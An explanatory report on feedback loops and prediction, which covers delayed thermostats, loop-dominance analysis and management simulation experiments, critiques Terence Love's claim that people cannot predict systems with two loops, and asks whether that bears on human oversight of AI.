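# Human prediction of AI systems with many feedback loops, and whether their opacity is permanent

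## Feedback loops, prediction and opacity

A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a change in a quantity goes on to affect that same quantity. Engineers, ecologists and economists use the idea to explain why a heated room holds its temperature, or why a population grows and then levels off. AI systems also contain feedback loops, in how developers train them and in how they run. People are poor at working out in their heads what several interacting loops will do, and Terence Love, a design researcher, has claimed that the unaided mind fails with as few as two. The implications for AI oversight would depend on whether only unaided people fail at this, people using computers also fail, or no method of prediction can succeed.

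A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, when people have more children, those children grow up and have children of their own. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when a room cools below the thermostat setting and the furnace comes on to warm it. Gain is the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a change. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, turning the amplifier up far enough makes each sound return louder than it left, and the system howls. Delay is the time between a cause in a loop and its effect. Someone who turns a shower tap and feels no change may turn it further, and then the water comes out too hot. In *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2015), the systems analyst Donella Meadows explains that every loop has some delay because the information it carries can change only what happens next, not the behaviour that produced it.

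When several feedback loops act on the same quantity, the dominant loop is the one that governs the system's behaviour at a given time. Meadows's example is a leaky house on a cold night. The furnace pulls the room towards the thermostat setting, and the leak pulls it towards the outside temperature. In mild weather the furnace loop dominates. As the night gets colder, the house loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it and the room cools, even though the loops are still connected in the same way.

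Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* defines loop dominance exactly for systems with one accumulating quantity, x. If the rate at which x changes increases as x rises, reinforcing feedback dominates; if the rate decreases, balancing feedback dominates. For example, suppose a population grows at the rate ax − bx², where the first term represents growth and the second represents crowding. The slope of that rate is a − 2bx, which changes sign at x = a/(2b), half the population's eventual maximum. At that point, dominance shifts from the reinforcing loop to the balancing loop without requiring any change outside the system.

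### One balancing loop with a delay

Even a single loop can behave in several ways. Consider the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

and read x as the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, with t in minutes. Every minute the thermostat corrects the temperature by k times the error, but it works from a reading that is one minute old. The system has one balancing loop, one fixed delay and a gain of size k. Starting from 1 and 1, it produces these values, rounded to two places:

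| k | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | x(4) | x(5) | x(6) | x(7) | x(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 |

At k = 0.2, the error fades smoothly. At k = 0.5, it overshoots and oscillates, but the oscillations die out. At k = 1, it repeats the same six-step cycle indefinitely. At k = 1.2, the oscillations grow, with successive extremes of −1.40, 1.91, −2.55 and 3.33.

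The thresholds between these behaviours come from a short piece of algebra. Suppose that each step multiplies x by the same number λ, so that x(t) = λᵗ. Putting this into the rule and dividing by λᵗ⁻¹ gives

λ² − λ + k = 0, and so λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2.

For k between 0 and 0.25, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without crossing zero. At exactly 0.25 they merge into a double root of ½. *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (Braverman, Chatzarakis and Stavroulakis, 2016) works through this case as an example. Above 0.25 the quantity under the root sign is negative, so both values of λ are complex. Multiplying by a complex number rotates as well as rescales, and the rotation makes the error oscillate. The two roots multiply to k and are equal in size, so each has size √k. The swings therefore shrink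 when k is below 1, hold steady at 1 and grow above it. At k = 1 the rotation is 60 degrees per step, which is why the error returns to its starting value after six steps.

Without the delay, the rule becomes x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t). With k = 1.2, the same correction strength that made the values diverge in the table, the values run 1, −0.2, 0.04, and the room has nearly settled in two steps.

All four rows of the table share one loop diagram, so the diagram alone does not determine the behaviour. The swings at k = 1.2 grow with no reinforcing loop, although The Systems Thinker's *Reinforcing and Balancing Loops* states that at least one reinforcing loop stands behind every growth or decay. That is a fair rule of thumb for smooth growth. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (2012) concerns a population model in which crowding acts after a time lag. Close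 to equilibrium, that model reduces to the rule above, with the same critical value of 1. The paper also notes that ecologists had come to assume that a single-species model that is stable near its equilibrium is stable from any starting point, until a counterexample was found in a related equation with a delay of three steps or more.

Inferring behaviour from a diagram is even harder when a system has many loops. Kampmann observed in *Feedback Loop Gains and System Behavior* (1996) that nobody had fully developed the theory for large systems, beyond classroom examples and a guide to intuition.

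### The same loop in the training of neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, a calculation of how the error would change if the weights changed. When many machines share the work, a gradient can arrive after the system has replaced the weights it was calculated from. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, showed that close to a solution, the expected deviation from it then follows the thermostat rule. Here k is the learning rate (the size of the steps) times the curvature of the error, and the delay τ can be any number of steps. The deviation dies out as long as k stays below 2·sin(π/(4τ+2)). That limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one step and about 0.15 with a delay of ten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*,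 derived the same bound and simulated k = 0.2 with a delay of ten, which diverged as the bound predicts.

The formula covers plain gradient descent near a solution. Practical training uses more complex update rules, called optimizers, and the choice of optimizer can matter more than the delay. Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained 360-million-parameter language models with and without a one-step delay in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier*. With AdamW, long the standard optimizer, the delay raised the final loss (the measure of error) from 2.612 to 2.890. With the newer Muon, the delay raised the loss only from 2.578 to 2.590.

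Momentum, the practice of carrying part of earlier steps into the next one, affects training under delay in ways that a drawing of the feedback loop doesn't show. Giladi and colleagues calculated that ordinary momentum narrows the range of stable learning rates under delay, and advised switching it off when delays are long. Zmushko and colleagues, however, found that more momentum consistently reduced the damage from a one-step delay. Both findings can be right, because the first is about which learning rates are stable and the second is about the final loss.

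A delayed loop can also appear stable for a long time before it fails. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, developers often have a slightly outdated copy of the model generate the answers while the main copy learns from them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates passed before the outdated copy received new weights. In models of one and three billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to that interval. Lowering the rate sometimes stabilized an unstable run and sometimes only delayed its collapse, while the reward kept rising in the meantime.

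Other warning signs are imperfect too. *GAC* (2026), a paper on the same kind of training, links collapse to successive gradients starting to point the same way. In up-to-date training, their directions stay nearly unrelated. Song and colleagues caution that low similarity between gradients alone does not guarantee that a run is stable.

### Where AI systems contain loops

Training a neural network is a feedback loop in which the weights determine the network's outputs, the outputs determine the error, and the error determines the next change to the weights. This loop stops when training ends, but others may run while the system is in use. A recurrent network carries its internal state from one step into the next. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and adds each token to the text it reads before producing the next. An agent, here a program that uses a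 model to take actions such as running code, chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. When several agents share a market or a code base, each one's actions change the conditions the others react to.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a further loop, in which people's choices on a platform become training data for its recommender, which then influences their next choices. The work it reviews includes a traffic simulation in which navigation services may lengthen journeys once enough drivers use them. Another simulation sends police to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find more crime where they are present, their reports go back into the model, and the recorded pattern drifts away from the historical data. Pedreschi and colleagues note that outsiders do not know how often companies retrain the recommenders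 on real platforms, which means that the delay in the loop is not public.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops around automated decisions by which part of the process the decision affects. A decision can affect who comes forward, what those people are like, what is recorded about them, how their cases turn out, and the model itself. Several loops can act at once. If a speech recognizer serves non-native speakers badly, they stop using it, its new training data come from native speakers, and it may get even worse for non-native speakers. Such loops can also reduce a bias, so finding one is not enough to tell whether the bias will grow or shrink.

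In this scheme, the prediction step is outside every loop. It usually just applies a learned function to a new input. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also has no feedback within a single forward pass, the computation that turns a given text into probabilities for the next token. Each layer works on what earlier layers have produced, and nothing returns from a later layer to an earlier one, so feedback does not explain why a single pass may be very hard to follow. Feedback occurs outside the pass, when a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

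### Three questions about prediction

Arguments about whether people can predict what AI systems will do often mix up three questions. The first is what a person can predict in their head. The second is what a person can predict with aids such as mathematics, simulation, other AI systems or mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it). The third is what any predictor could know, with any tools.

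The thermostat rule shows how much prediction can depend on the tools a person has. A reader can't tell from the rule's wording that the system settles when k = 0.9 but not when k = 1.1. To work this out mentally, a person must keep track of two changing values through a long series of multiplications. With a pencil and the quadratic formula, the same person can find the answer in a minute.

Suppose the best available measurement puts k at 1.00, to two decimal places, and we want to predict how large the swings will be after 10,000 steps. If the true value is 0.999, they will have shrunk to less than one per cent of their original size. If it is 1.001, they will have grown about 150-fold. No predictor can tell from that measurement which will happen. A more precise measurement would settle it, so this is a tool gap, meaning a failure that better instruments or theory could remove. A failure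 that would remain however good the tools became is a fundamental barrier.

Whether a system is predictable or unpredictable depends on who is predicting and what they want to predict. A measurement too rough for long-range prediction can be adequate for predicting the next ten steps. Opacity is also relative. A system is opaque to a person who cannot, with the tools they have, follow the workings that matter. Philosophers disagree about whether such opacity can be permanent. One candidate for a fundamental barrier is computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a process's outcome faster than by running its steps.

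Love's claim concerns unaided prediction. Even if it is entirely correct, it leaves the other two questions open, much as we can infer little about what engineers can calculate from how hard it is to multiply eight-digit numbers mentally.

Some of the difficulty of prediction may also come from outside the feedback loops. Meadows distinguishes between whether a system would respond to its driving conditions as a model predicts and whether those conditions will occur, and treats the second question as guesswork. An overseer might know exactly how an agent responds to any given web page and still not know which pages it will encounter.

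### Predicting an output and understanding it

Predicting what a system will do is different from understanding why it does it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers who hold a network's weights can compute its output for any input, exactly and repeatably, without understanding the network. They compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which the listener has only outside reasons to believe, such as the oracle's track record.

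Running a copy of a model once is enough to predict the result of a single forward pass exactly. A copy is not enough to predict an agent, because the agent's next step depends on how the outside world responds to its actions.

On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, understanding involves compression into a short explanation from which one can reproduce what has happened and predict new cases. A person who fills in the table above by repeated subtraction predicts every entry without needing such an explanation. A person who knows that the swings scale by √k at each step can also say what happens at untried values of k, and why. But even with this understanding, that person cannot forecast step 10,000 if they know k only to two decimals, as 1.00.

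Matching outputs do not show that an explanation is right, either. One program could generate the thermostat's values step by step and another could calculate them directly from the formula for λ, and both would print the same values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that an explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They conjecture that people can find and understand such explanations, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle holds.

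## Terence Love's claim that people fail at two feedback loops

Systems science studies organizations, ecosystems and other wholes through the connections between their parts. Some practitioners gather the people involved in a problem and ask them how the system works and what would improve it. Love (2023), in *The 2 Feedback Loop Axiom*, argues that this method cannot work for most of the problems practitioners take on, because nobody can mentally predict what a system will do when two or more feedback loops shape its behaviour. He presents this as a biological limit, like the limits on human height and marathon times.

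Love's paper describes a test in which people mentally explore a practical problem that has at least two feedback loops and a known mathematical solution. They say whether they feel they understand the system and can predict it, then predict its behaviour under stated conditions. The tester compares their predictions with the calculated answer. Love reports that most people say they understand, and that "typically around 100%" of them get the prediction wrong. With one loop, many people succeed and some fail, so he places the absolute boundary at two.

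Love calls the participants' misplaced confidence a delusion and suggests it has led systems professionals to claim an understanding they cannot have. He cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who observed that people protect a high opinion of their own competence by overlooking data that contradict their hypotheses.

Love argues that asking more people does not help. A group can pool its knowledge because each member can hold part of it and tell the others, but predicting a system with interacting loops requires one mind to hold all the information at once. If no member can do that, he says, their individual answers will be wrong, and combining them will not correct the errors.

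Love also proposes using the bound to define complexity. Simple and complicated systems have at most one loop and differ in their number of parts. Complex systems have two or more loops, however many parts they have, and people can predict their behaviour using mathematics. He reserves "chaotic" for systems that nobody can predict in any way, and "hyper-complex" for systems whose structure and purposes change too much for causal modelling.

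### Forrester's argument from 1971

Love builds on the work of Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who pioneered system dynamics, a way of modelling companies, cities and other systems on a computer as accumulating quantities (stocks), flows and feedback loops. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) says that a mental model contains assumptions about how the parts of a system affect one another and expectations about what they will do together. He thought people usually get the assumptions roughly right and the expectations wrong.

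Forrester's evidence came from building computer models of what particular people believed. The modellers refined each model until the person accepted all its assumptions, and then ran it. The simulated system usually did not behave as the person had expected. Forrester concluded that people reason badly from their own assumptions, and that collecting more data would not fix this. But the procedure may exaggerate the failure. Forrester calls mental models fuzzy and incomplete, and a computer model needs definite numbers. Someone who believes cheap housing attracts newcomers may have no view on how many arrive each year, so part of the mismatch could come from numbers the modeller supplied.

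Forrester's best-known example is a model of a city in which low-cost housing draws in low-income people until they far outnumber the jobs. The housing also occupies land that employers could have built on. Building more of it therefore deepens the poverty it was meant to relieve, which creates pressure to build still more. He found the same pattern in troubled companies, where the staff's remedy was causing the trouble and they responded by intensifying the remedy.

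Love's claim is much stronger than Forrester's. Forrester wrote that the mind, alone or in a group, is "most apt" to draw the wrong conclusions, and he changed this to "apt" when he revised the paper in 1995. He described a tendency and gave no number of loops at which it begins. Like Love, he traced the weakness to biology, arguing that people had not needed to understand such systems until recently in their evolution, but he did not test this explanation.

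Forrester's remedy was simulation, because a computer reliably works out what a set of assumptions implies. But it does this even when the assumptions are wrong. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* compares Forrester's later model of the whole world with what has happened since. World output, adjusted for inflation, is now about five times its 1970 level. Most of the growth came from Asia, Europe and North America, where forest cover has nevertheless risen by 2.6 per cent since 1990. The worldwide death rate from air pollution has almost halved over roughly the same period. According to the magazine, Forrester's model implied that none of this should have been possible.

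### What Love's evidence supports

In his paper, Love reports no experiment that another researcher could check, and he gives no data or statistics. He does not say how many people took part, what they had to predict, or how close an answer had to be to count as right. If only an exact number counts, nearly everyone will fail at almost any task, with or without feedback.

Some systems with two feedback loops are easy to predict. Suppose births add 1 per cent to a town's population each year, deaths remove 3 per cent, and nobody moves in or out. Births form a reinforcing loop and deaths a balancing loop. Anyone who can compare 1 with 3 can predict that the town will shrink, so two loops can't be an absolute limit. Love could reply that he means loops that interact in harder ways, for example when dominance shifts from one to the other. That claim would be more plausible, but the limit would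 then depend on how the loops interact rather than on their number.

People can also fail at systems with only one loop. Few could work out in their heads that the swings of the delayed thermostat, a single-loop system, grow at a gain of 1.2. Love writes that the limitation "occurs widely" with one loop, and infers that the boundary lies somewhere between one and two. But if many people fail with one loop and more fail with two, performance may decline as systems get harder, without a boundary. He quotes Linda Sweeney and John Sterman, who found that performance deteriorates rapidly once a task has even modest dynamic complexity, which is consistent with either a steep decline or a sharp cut-off. To establish a cut-off, an experimenter would have to vary the number of loops while keeping the number of variables, the delays and the arithmetic the same.

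Love lists filling a bath among his simple two-loop problems, but the standard bathtub task contains no feedback loop. People see how fast water runs in and out over time and have to draw the water level, which affects neither flow. Their errors must therefore have some other cause. A bath can have loops, for instance if someone watches the level and adjusts the tap, but Love does not describe the version he has in mind.

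Love does not show that the cause is biological. He cites research on prediction as a basic function of the brain, but none that measures how many loops a brain can follow. Poor training, or a habit of overlooking feedback, could produce the same wrong answers. His comparison with height and running speed does not support a limit that is the same for everyone, because those traits vary from person to person. By analogy, some people should manage two loops and a few should manage three. Calling the limit an axiom or a law, as he does, does not establish it, because what people can predict has to be tested by experiment.

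His argument about groups also has a gap, because a group's average can be right even when every member is wrong. If the right answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 95 and 145, their average is exactly 100. Averaging won't help if everyone errs in the same direction, as they might if they all overlooked the same delay. Finding out whether people's errors cancel out would require an experiment.

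Love also concludes that there is no value in asking anyone for opinions about managing a system with two or more loops. But Forrester built his company models from what employees said about their own decisions, because he thought they described those decisions fairly accurately. Even if Love's limit were correct, participants could supply the assumptions and leave the prediction to a computer.

### Why the number of loops is a poor measure

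Love's definition of complexity is ambiguous, though he considers it unambiguous, because a system's loops can be counted in more than one way. The town above has two loops if the modeller draws births and deaths separately, but one if the modeller combines them into a net loss of 2 per cent a year. The population follows the same path in both versions, but only the two-loop version is complex by Love's definition.

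Larger models have the same ambiguity. Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020), in *Finding the Loops that Matter*, compare two loops in a model of a service company that are identical except for a short stretch between the hiring that managers want and the order for new staff. They also tried simplifying models by connecting the stocks directly and leaving out the variables in between. This merged routes that ran between the same stocks, which lowered the loop count.

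The number of loops also grows very quickly with the number of variables. If each of n variables directly affects every other, the number of distinct loops is

L(n) = Σ n(n−1)…(n−k+1) / k, summed over k from 2 to n.

Here k is the number of variables in a loop. The product in the numerator counts the ways of listing k different variables in order. Each loop appears in k of those lists, because a list can start at any variable in the loop, so the formula divides by k. With three variables there are 3·2/2 = 3 loops of length two and 3·2·1/3 = 2 loops of length three, or five in total. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the totals for larger n in entry A006231.

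| Variables | Links | Distinct loops | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,112,073 | 81 |

These totals exclude loops from a variable straight back to itself. If those were included, two variables that affect each other and themselves would have three loops, so Love's bound would cover almost any pair of interacting quantities.

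The last column gives a much smaller count, the number of independent loops. Kampmann proposed analysing a set of loops in which none can be obtained by adding and subtracting the links of the others. When every variable can reach every other, the number of independent loops is the number of links minus the number of variables plus one. With three variables A, B and C and six links, that gives 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. The fifth loop is redundant because the two long loops, A→B→C→A and A→C→B→A, together use each of the six links once, as do the three short loops between pairs.

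Counting only independent loops does not fix Love's definition, because their number also depends on how the modeller draws the system. The town has two when births and deaths are separate and one when the modeller combines them. A set of independent loops can also leave out the loops that matter most. Eberlein and Schoenberg show this with an arms race among three countries, each of which bases its weapons target on the other two countries' totals. A aims for 100 per cent of B's total and 90 per cent of C's; B aims for 100 per cent of A's and 110 per cent of C's; and C aims for 110 per cent of A's and 90 per cent of B's.

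The model has eight loops. Three adjust a country's stock towards its own target, three connect pairs of countries, and two run through all three countries in opposite directions. Multiplying the percentages round each pair gives 1, 0.99 and 0.99, so no pair can sustain growth by itself. The product round all three countries is 1.21 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. Eberlein and Schoenberg find that the adjustment and pairwise loops matter most at the start, and the two long loops dominate from about time 50.

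They give the shortest independent set as the six short loops, leaving out both long ones. By the formula above, the set should have seven loops, so it ought to include one of the long ones. Both are the same length, however, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. Either way, the modeller could not tell from inspecting the diagram which loops will govern the behaviour or when.

### How modellers handle many loops

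At each step, a simulation calculates the next value of every variable from the current values. The work per step depends on the number of equations, and the loops affect the results whether or not anyone has identified them. This is how Forrester could simulate a city with his published model, Urban Dynamics, which has more than 43 million loops.

Simulation alone does not show which loops produced the behaviour. Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019) proposed a method for finding out, called Loops that Matter, in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*. It starts by giving each link a score for how much of the change in one variable came from the change in another. Suppose z = 2x + y, and in one step x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5. Then z rises by 5. The change in x alone would have raised it by 4, so the link from x to z scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5.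 A link from a flow to a stock scores the size of the flow divided by the stock's net change. A link gets a minus sign if an increase in the first variable lowers the second.

A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links. To compare loops, the method divides each loop's score by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores, which gives a share between −1 and 1. One or more loops are dominant when together they account for at least half of the change across all the stocks in the chosen period.

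Schoenberg and colleagues tested the method on a model in which a new product spreads through a market of a million people, starting with one buyer. Buyers persuade others to buy, which forms the reinforcing loop, while the shrinking supply of people who have not yet bought forms the balancing loop. At the start, the reinforcing loop has a share of 1. After 9.5625 years, its share is 0.512 and the balancing loop's is −0.488. One time step later the sizes have swapped, and by year 15 the balancing loop accounts for everything. The switch comes when about half the market has bought and sales stop accelerating, as Richardson's analysis of loop dominance predicts.

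This example also shows why it matters what Love's participants had to predict. The model has two interacting loops, and first one dominates, then the other. Someone who has watched a fad spread could still guess that sales will start slowly, speed up and then level off, but very few people could work out in their heads that the turning point comes after about 9.6 years.

In large models, even a computer cannot practically score every loop. Eberlein and Schoenberg therefore search for strong loops at each point in a simulation, or at most points. Starting from each stock, their program follows the strongest links first and abandons a route when it reaches a variable that an earlier route reached with a higher score. This saves a lot of work but can miss the strongest loop. In one small example, a search from one starting point finds a loop with a score of 100 and misses one with a score of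 1,000.

| Model | All loops | Loops found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Market growth | 19 | 19 |
| Service quality | 104 | 76 |
| Economic cycles | 494 | 261 |
| World3-03 (population, resources and pollution) | 330,574 | 2,709 |
| Urban Dynamics | 43,722,744 | 20,172 |

The search missed one of the 15 most important loops in the service model and two of the top 40 in the economic model. The missing loops closely resembled ones it found. Eberlein and Schoenberg could not check the Urban Dynamics result against the full list. After they dropped every loop that contributed less than 0.1 per cent of the behaviour, fewer than 200 remained, which a person can read through but could hardly keep in mind at once.

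Schoenberg and colleagues describe the limitations of Loops that Matter. Every score is zero when nothing is changing. If births exactly balance deaths, both loops score zero, even though the population stays level only because both continue. The method can also mislead when an outside force drives most of the behaviour. The scores do not measure speed, so a lone reinforcing loop scores 1 whether a population grows by 1 per cent a year or by 10. They describe one completed run, so a modeller who changes the settings has to simulate again.

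Other methods fill some of these gaps. Eigenvalue elasticity analysis calculates values like λ in the thermostat rule and measures how much each one changes when a loop's gain changes. It still works at equilibrium if the model is close to linear, but it requires smooth equations. To apply it to his service model, Rogelio Oliva had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which altered the model's results. The pathway participation metric and its successor, Loop Impact, explain the behaviour of one stock at a time. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback* (2020) proposes a single measure for loops that pass through several stocks.

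These methods sometimes identify different loops as dominant. *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) describes the results of Loops that Matter as matching those of the pathway and eigenvalue methods. But in a model of a firm whose workforce and inventory oscillate after a jump in demand, Schoenberg and colleagues attribute the oscillation to one loop that runs through both. Pathway analyses show dominance alternating between that loop and a shorter one within the workforce, and further measures are needed to identify the same cause. Modellers can therefore disagree about how to explain the simulated firm's behaviour even when they can predict it exactly.

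### Extending the bound to AI

Love's paper does not mention AI, and nobody appears to have published an application of his bound to AI. Anyone who uses the bound to argue that people cannot oversee AI needs premises that Love does not supply. The bound would have to hold for the people who oversee AI and the questions they ask, and at least two interacting loops would have to shape the behaviour in question. The second premise is plausible for agents that react to one another, but false for a single forward pass of a standard transformer, which contains no loop.

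Love's claim would rule out human oversight of AI systems only if overseers had to work without aids and had to predict the systems' behaviour. Developers already use a form of simulation when they run a copy of a model on test cases. Sometimes it is also enough to limit a system's behaviour without predicting it. If a bank enforces a $500 spending cap on a purchasing agent, the agent's owner knows the most it can spend, however many feedback loops affect what it buys.

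The conclusion that AI must remain opaque also assumes that no tool can make up for what the unaided mind lacks. Love's definition does not support that assumption, because he counts a system as complex only if mathematics can predict its behaviour.

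## The simulated product market and other management experiments

Love gave no data for his limit of two loops. Other researchers have collected data on related questions by having people manage simulated systems, recording every decision and varying the strength of the loops. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, had 122 people, most of them MBA students at MIT, run a company with a new product for ten simulated years.

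The simulated market goes through a boom and bust, a pattern that has ruined real companies. Atari, the video game maker, roughly doubled its sales every year, from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion in 1983. Within a year the market was saturated and sales had collapsed. Paich and Sterman wanted to know whether such busts happen partly because managers overlook feedback loops and delays. If so, people should fall further short of what a market allows when its feedback loops are stronger.

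### A new product in a simulated market

Demand depends on the same two loops as in Schoenberg and colleagues' model of a spreading product. Word of mouth creates a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking number of people who haven't bought yet creates a balancing one. Here customers also replace worn-out units, so sales drop after the peak and then settle at the replacement rate.

The player's company adds more loops. Each quarter, the player sets a price and a target for production capacity, and actual capacity moves towards the target with an average delay of four quarters. When orders exceed capacity, customers have to wait, and some go to the competitor. Experience also makes production cheaper. Every doubling of total output cuts the variable cost of a unit by 20 per cent, so a company that sells more can lower its price and sell more again. The competitor is a simulated firm with the same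 costs, which sets its price and capacity by simple rules.

Players therefore have to order capacity about a year before they need it, in a market that may stop growing in the meantime. Their own decisions can make this harder. A low price and rapid expansion bring customers in sooner, and those customers tell others about the product, so demand peaks higher and the market saturates earlier.

Paich and Sterman varied the number of purchases that each recent buyer sets off, which determines the gain of the word-of-mouth loop, and the fraction of customers who replace their unit each quarter. When few customers do, sales have further to fall after the peak. The five scenarios were a base case and the four combinations of half and double the base values. Participants played them in one of five orders, set by a Latin square so that each scenario appeared once in each position and practice did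 not favour any one scenario.

Participants did the task as homework over ten days, with no time limit on any decision. They had a written description of the market and a screen showing 19 variables, and they could call up the full history or a graph at any time. The simulation contained no random events. Their instructors graded their written analyses and gave them bonus points for profit. Participants could use paper, records and a computer display to help them predict, but they had to commit to each decision before they could see its effects.

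### Profits against a simple rule

Some of the scenarios offer much more profit than others, so Paich and Sterman divided each player's profit by the profit that a simple rule earned in the same scenario. The rule sets the capacity target C* at

C* = 0.5 · D · (1 + g)^2.88 · (B/C)^0.83.

Here D is the industry's latest sales, g is their latest growth rate, B is the company's backlog of orders and C is its present capacity. The rule's target is half the market, and it adds capacity when sales are growing or when the backlog is larger than the company can handle. It always sets the price 25 per cent above unit cost. It doesn't account for saturation, so it extrapolates growth until sales peak.

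On average, participants earned less than 24 per cent of what the rule earned. The rule did better in 492 of the 565 trials. The average hides large differences between the scenarios, which can be calculated from the effects that Paich and Sterman estimated:

| Word of mouth | Replacement rate | Average profit as a share of the rule's |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Double | 69% |
| Double | Double | 63% |
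| Base | Base | 24% |
| Half | Half | 14% |
| Double | Half | −52% |

The strength of word of mouth hardly matters when customers replace the product often, because sales fall only a little after the peak. But when customers rarely replaced it and word of mouth was strong, participants lost $121 million on average, while the rule earned $229 million.

One student's log shows how this happened. He planned to grow at the pace of the market, and during each of three successive expansions he vowed never to add capacity again. He then set a target of five million units. Orders peaked in quarter 12 at about 2.7 million. His capacity peaked in quarter 18 at 3.7 million, just as orders reached their lowest point. By quarter 21 he had lost $475 million, and he wrote "Fire the CEO." He recovered some of the money and finished with a loss of $268 million. Paich and Sterman present this as a typical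 first attempt.

Paich and Sterman call the rule naive and expected participants to do at least as well. It was somewhat less naive than that suggests, because they chose its two exponents by a computer search for the values that earned the most across the same five scenarios. No participant had anything comparable, so the comparison makes participants look worse than a comparison with an untuned rule would. The differences between scenarios are better supported, because they also appeared on other measures, including profit as a share of sales.

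The rule's success also makes it harder to infer from these results how well the participants could predict. The rule forecasts the market badly because it cannot anticipate the bust, but it manages the company well by correcting its course each quarter. A person could in principle do the same. Poor profits show that the participants controlled the company badly, but do not by themselves show that they could not predict it.

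### What five attempts taught

Participants improved with practice. They earned 13 per cent of the rule's profit on the first attempt and 63 per cent on the fifth, according to the averages that Paich and Sterman plot. The paper's regression estimates imply lower levels, about −12 and 54 per cent, but also a large improvement. The share of participants who beat the rule rose from under 4 per cent to 17 per cent.

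Paich and Sterman had hoped to find that participants improved most in the scenarios where the feedback loops did the most damage, which would have suggested that they were coming to understand the loops. The statistical tests showed no sign of this, but results varied so much between players that the tests could have missed a modest effect.

To see what had changed, Paich and Sterman fitted a more general version of the capacity rule to every trial. On average, it accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in capacity decisions. The exponent on market growth is 2.88 in the simple rule, but the fitted values averaged −0.06 in the first trial and 0.09 in the fifth and last. If industry sales have just grown by 10 per cent, the simple rule raises the capacity target by about 32 per cent. The average participant in the last trial raised it by less than 1 per cent, even though new capacity took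 a year to arrive.

Participants also paid less attention to current sales as they gained experience. The exponent on sales fell from 0.49 to 0.32. They had learned roughly how large the market would be once it settled, and their decisions came to depend more on that expectation. One student planned to build capacity early to the level of likely replacement sales, and held it at about two million units until quarter 30, even though orders climbed past five million. The student raised the price above the competitor's during the boom, but not by enough to prevent long delivery delays.

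This worked fairly well because the number of potential customers was the same in all five scenarios. Paich and Sterman point out that it would work much less well for a real product, whose market could be any size.

Pricing did not improve overall. Most participants matched the competitor's price cuts even when they could not fill their existing orders. A higher price would have earned them more per unit and slowed the boom.

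### Orders already placed

In the beer distribution game, participants play managers in a production and distribution chain. They order stock, wait for it to arrive, and try to keep total costs down while demand is uncertain. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reports that they produced large swings in orders and inventories, far from the best possible behaviour. He describes their ordering with a formula:

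orders = expected sales + a·(desired stock − actual stock) + b·(desired amount on order − actual amount on order).

The numbers a and b are the fractions of each gap that the manager tries to close in one period. Orders cannot fall below zero. If b is zero, the manager ignores orders already on their way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives and the table fills up. He found that participants also failed to allow for orders they had placed but not yet received.

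The delayed thermostat rule from the beginning of the report shows why this leads to swings. Suppose a shopkeeper is 100 units short, and an order placed at one stock count arrives only after the next. She orders enough to cover her expected sales, plus a fraction k of the shortage x. If she ignores what is on order, the shortage follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

With k = 1, she orders an extra 100 at the first count. At the second count she is still 100 short, so she orders another 100. The first delivery removes the shortage and the second creates a surplus of 100. She then cuts her orders for too long, and the six-step cycle in the thermostat table begins.

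Now suppose she subtracts the extra units already on order before she decides. Her new extra order is u(t) = k·(x(t) − u(t−1)). The quantity in brackets is exactly the shortage she will have at the next count, x(t+1), because the earlier order will have arrived by then. So she is correcting the future shortage, and from then on

x(t+2) = (1 − k)·x(t+1).

This is the thermostat rule without the delay. With k = 1, the first delivery ends the shortage for good. Deliveries are as slow as before, but she no longer orders the same goods twice.

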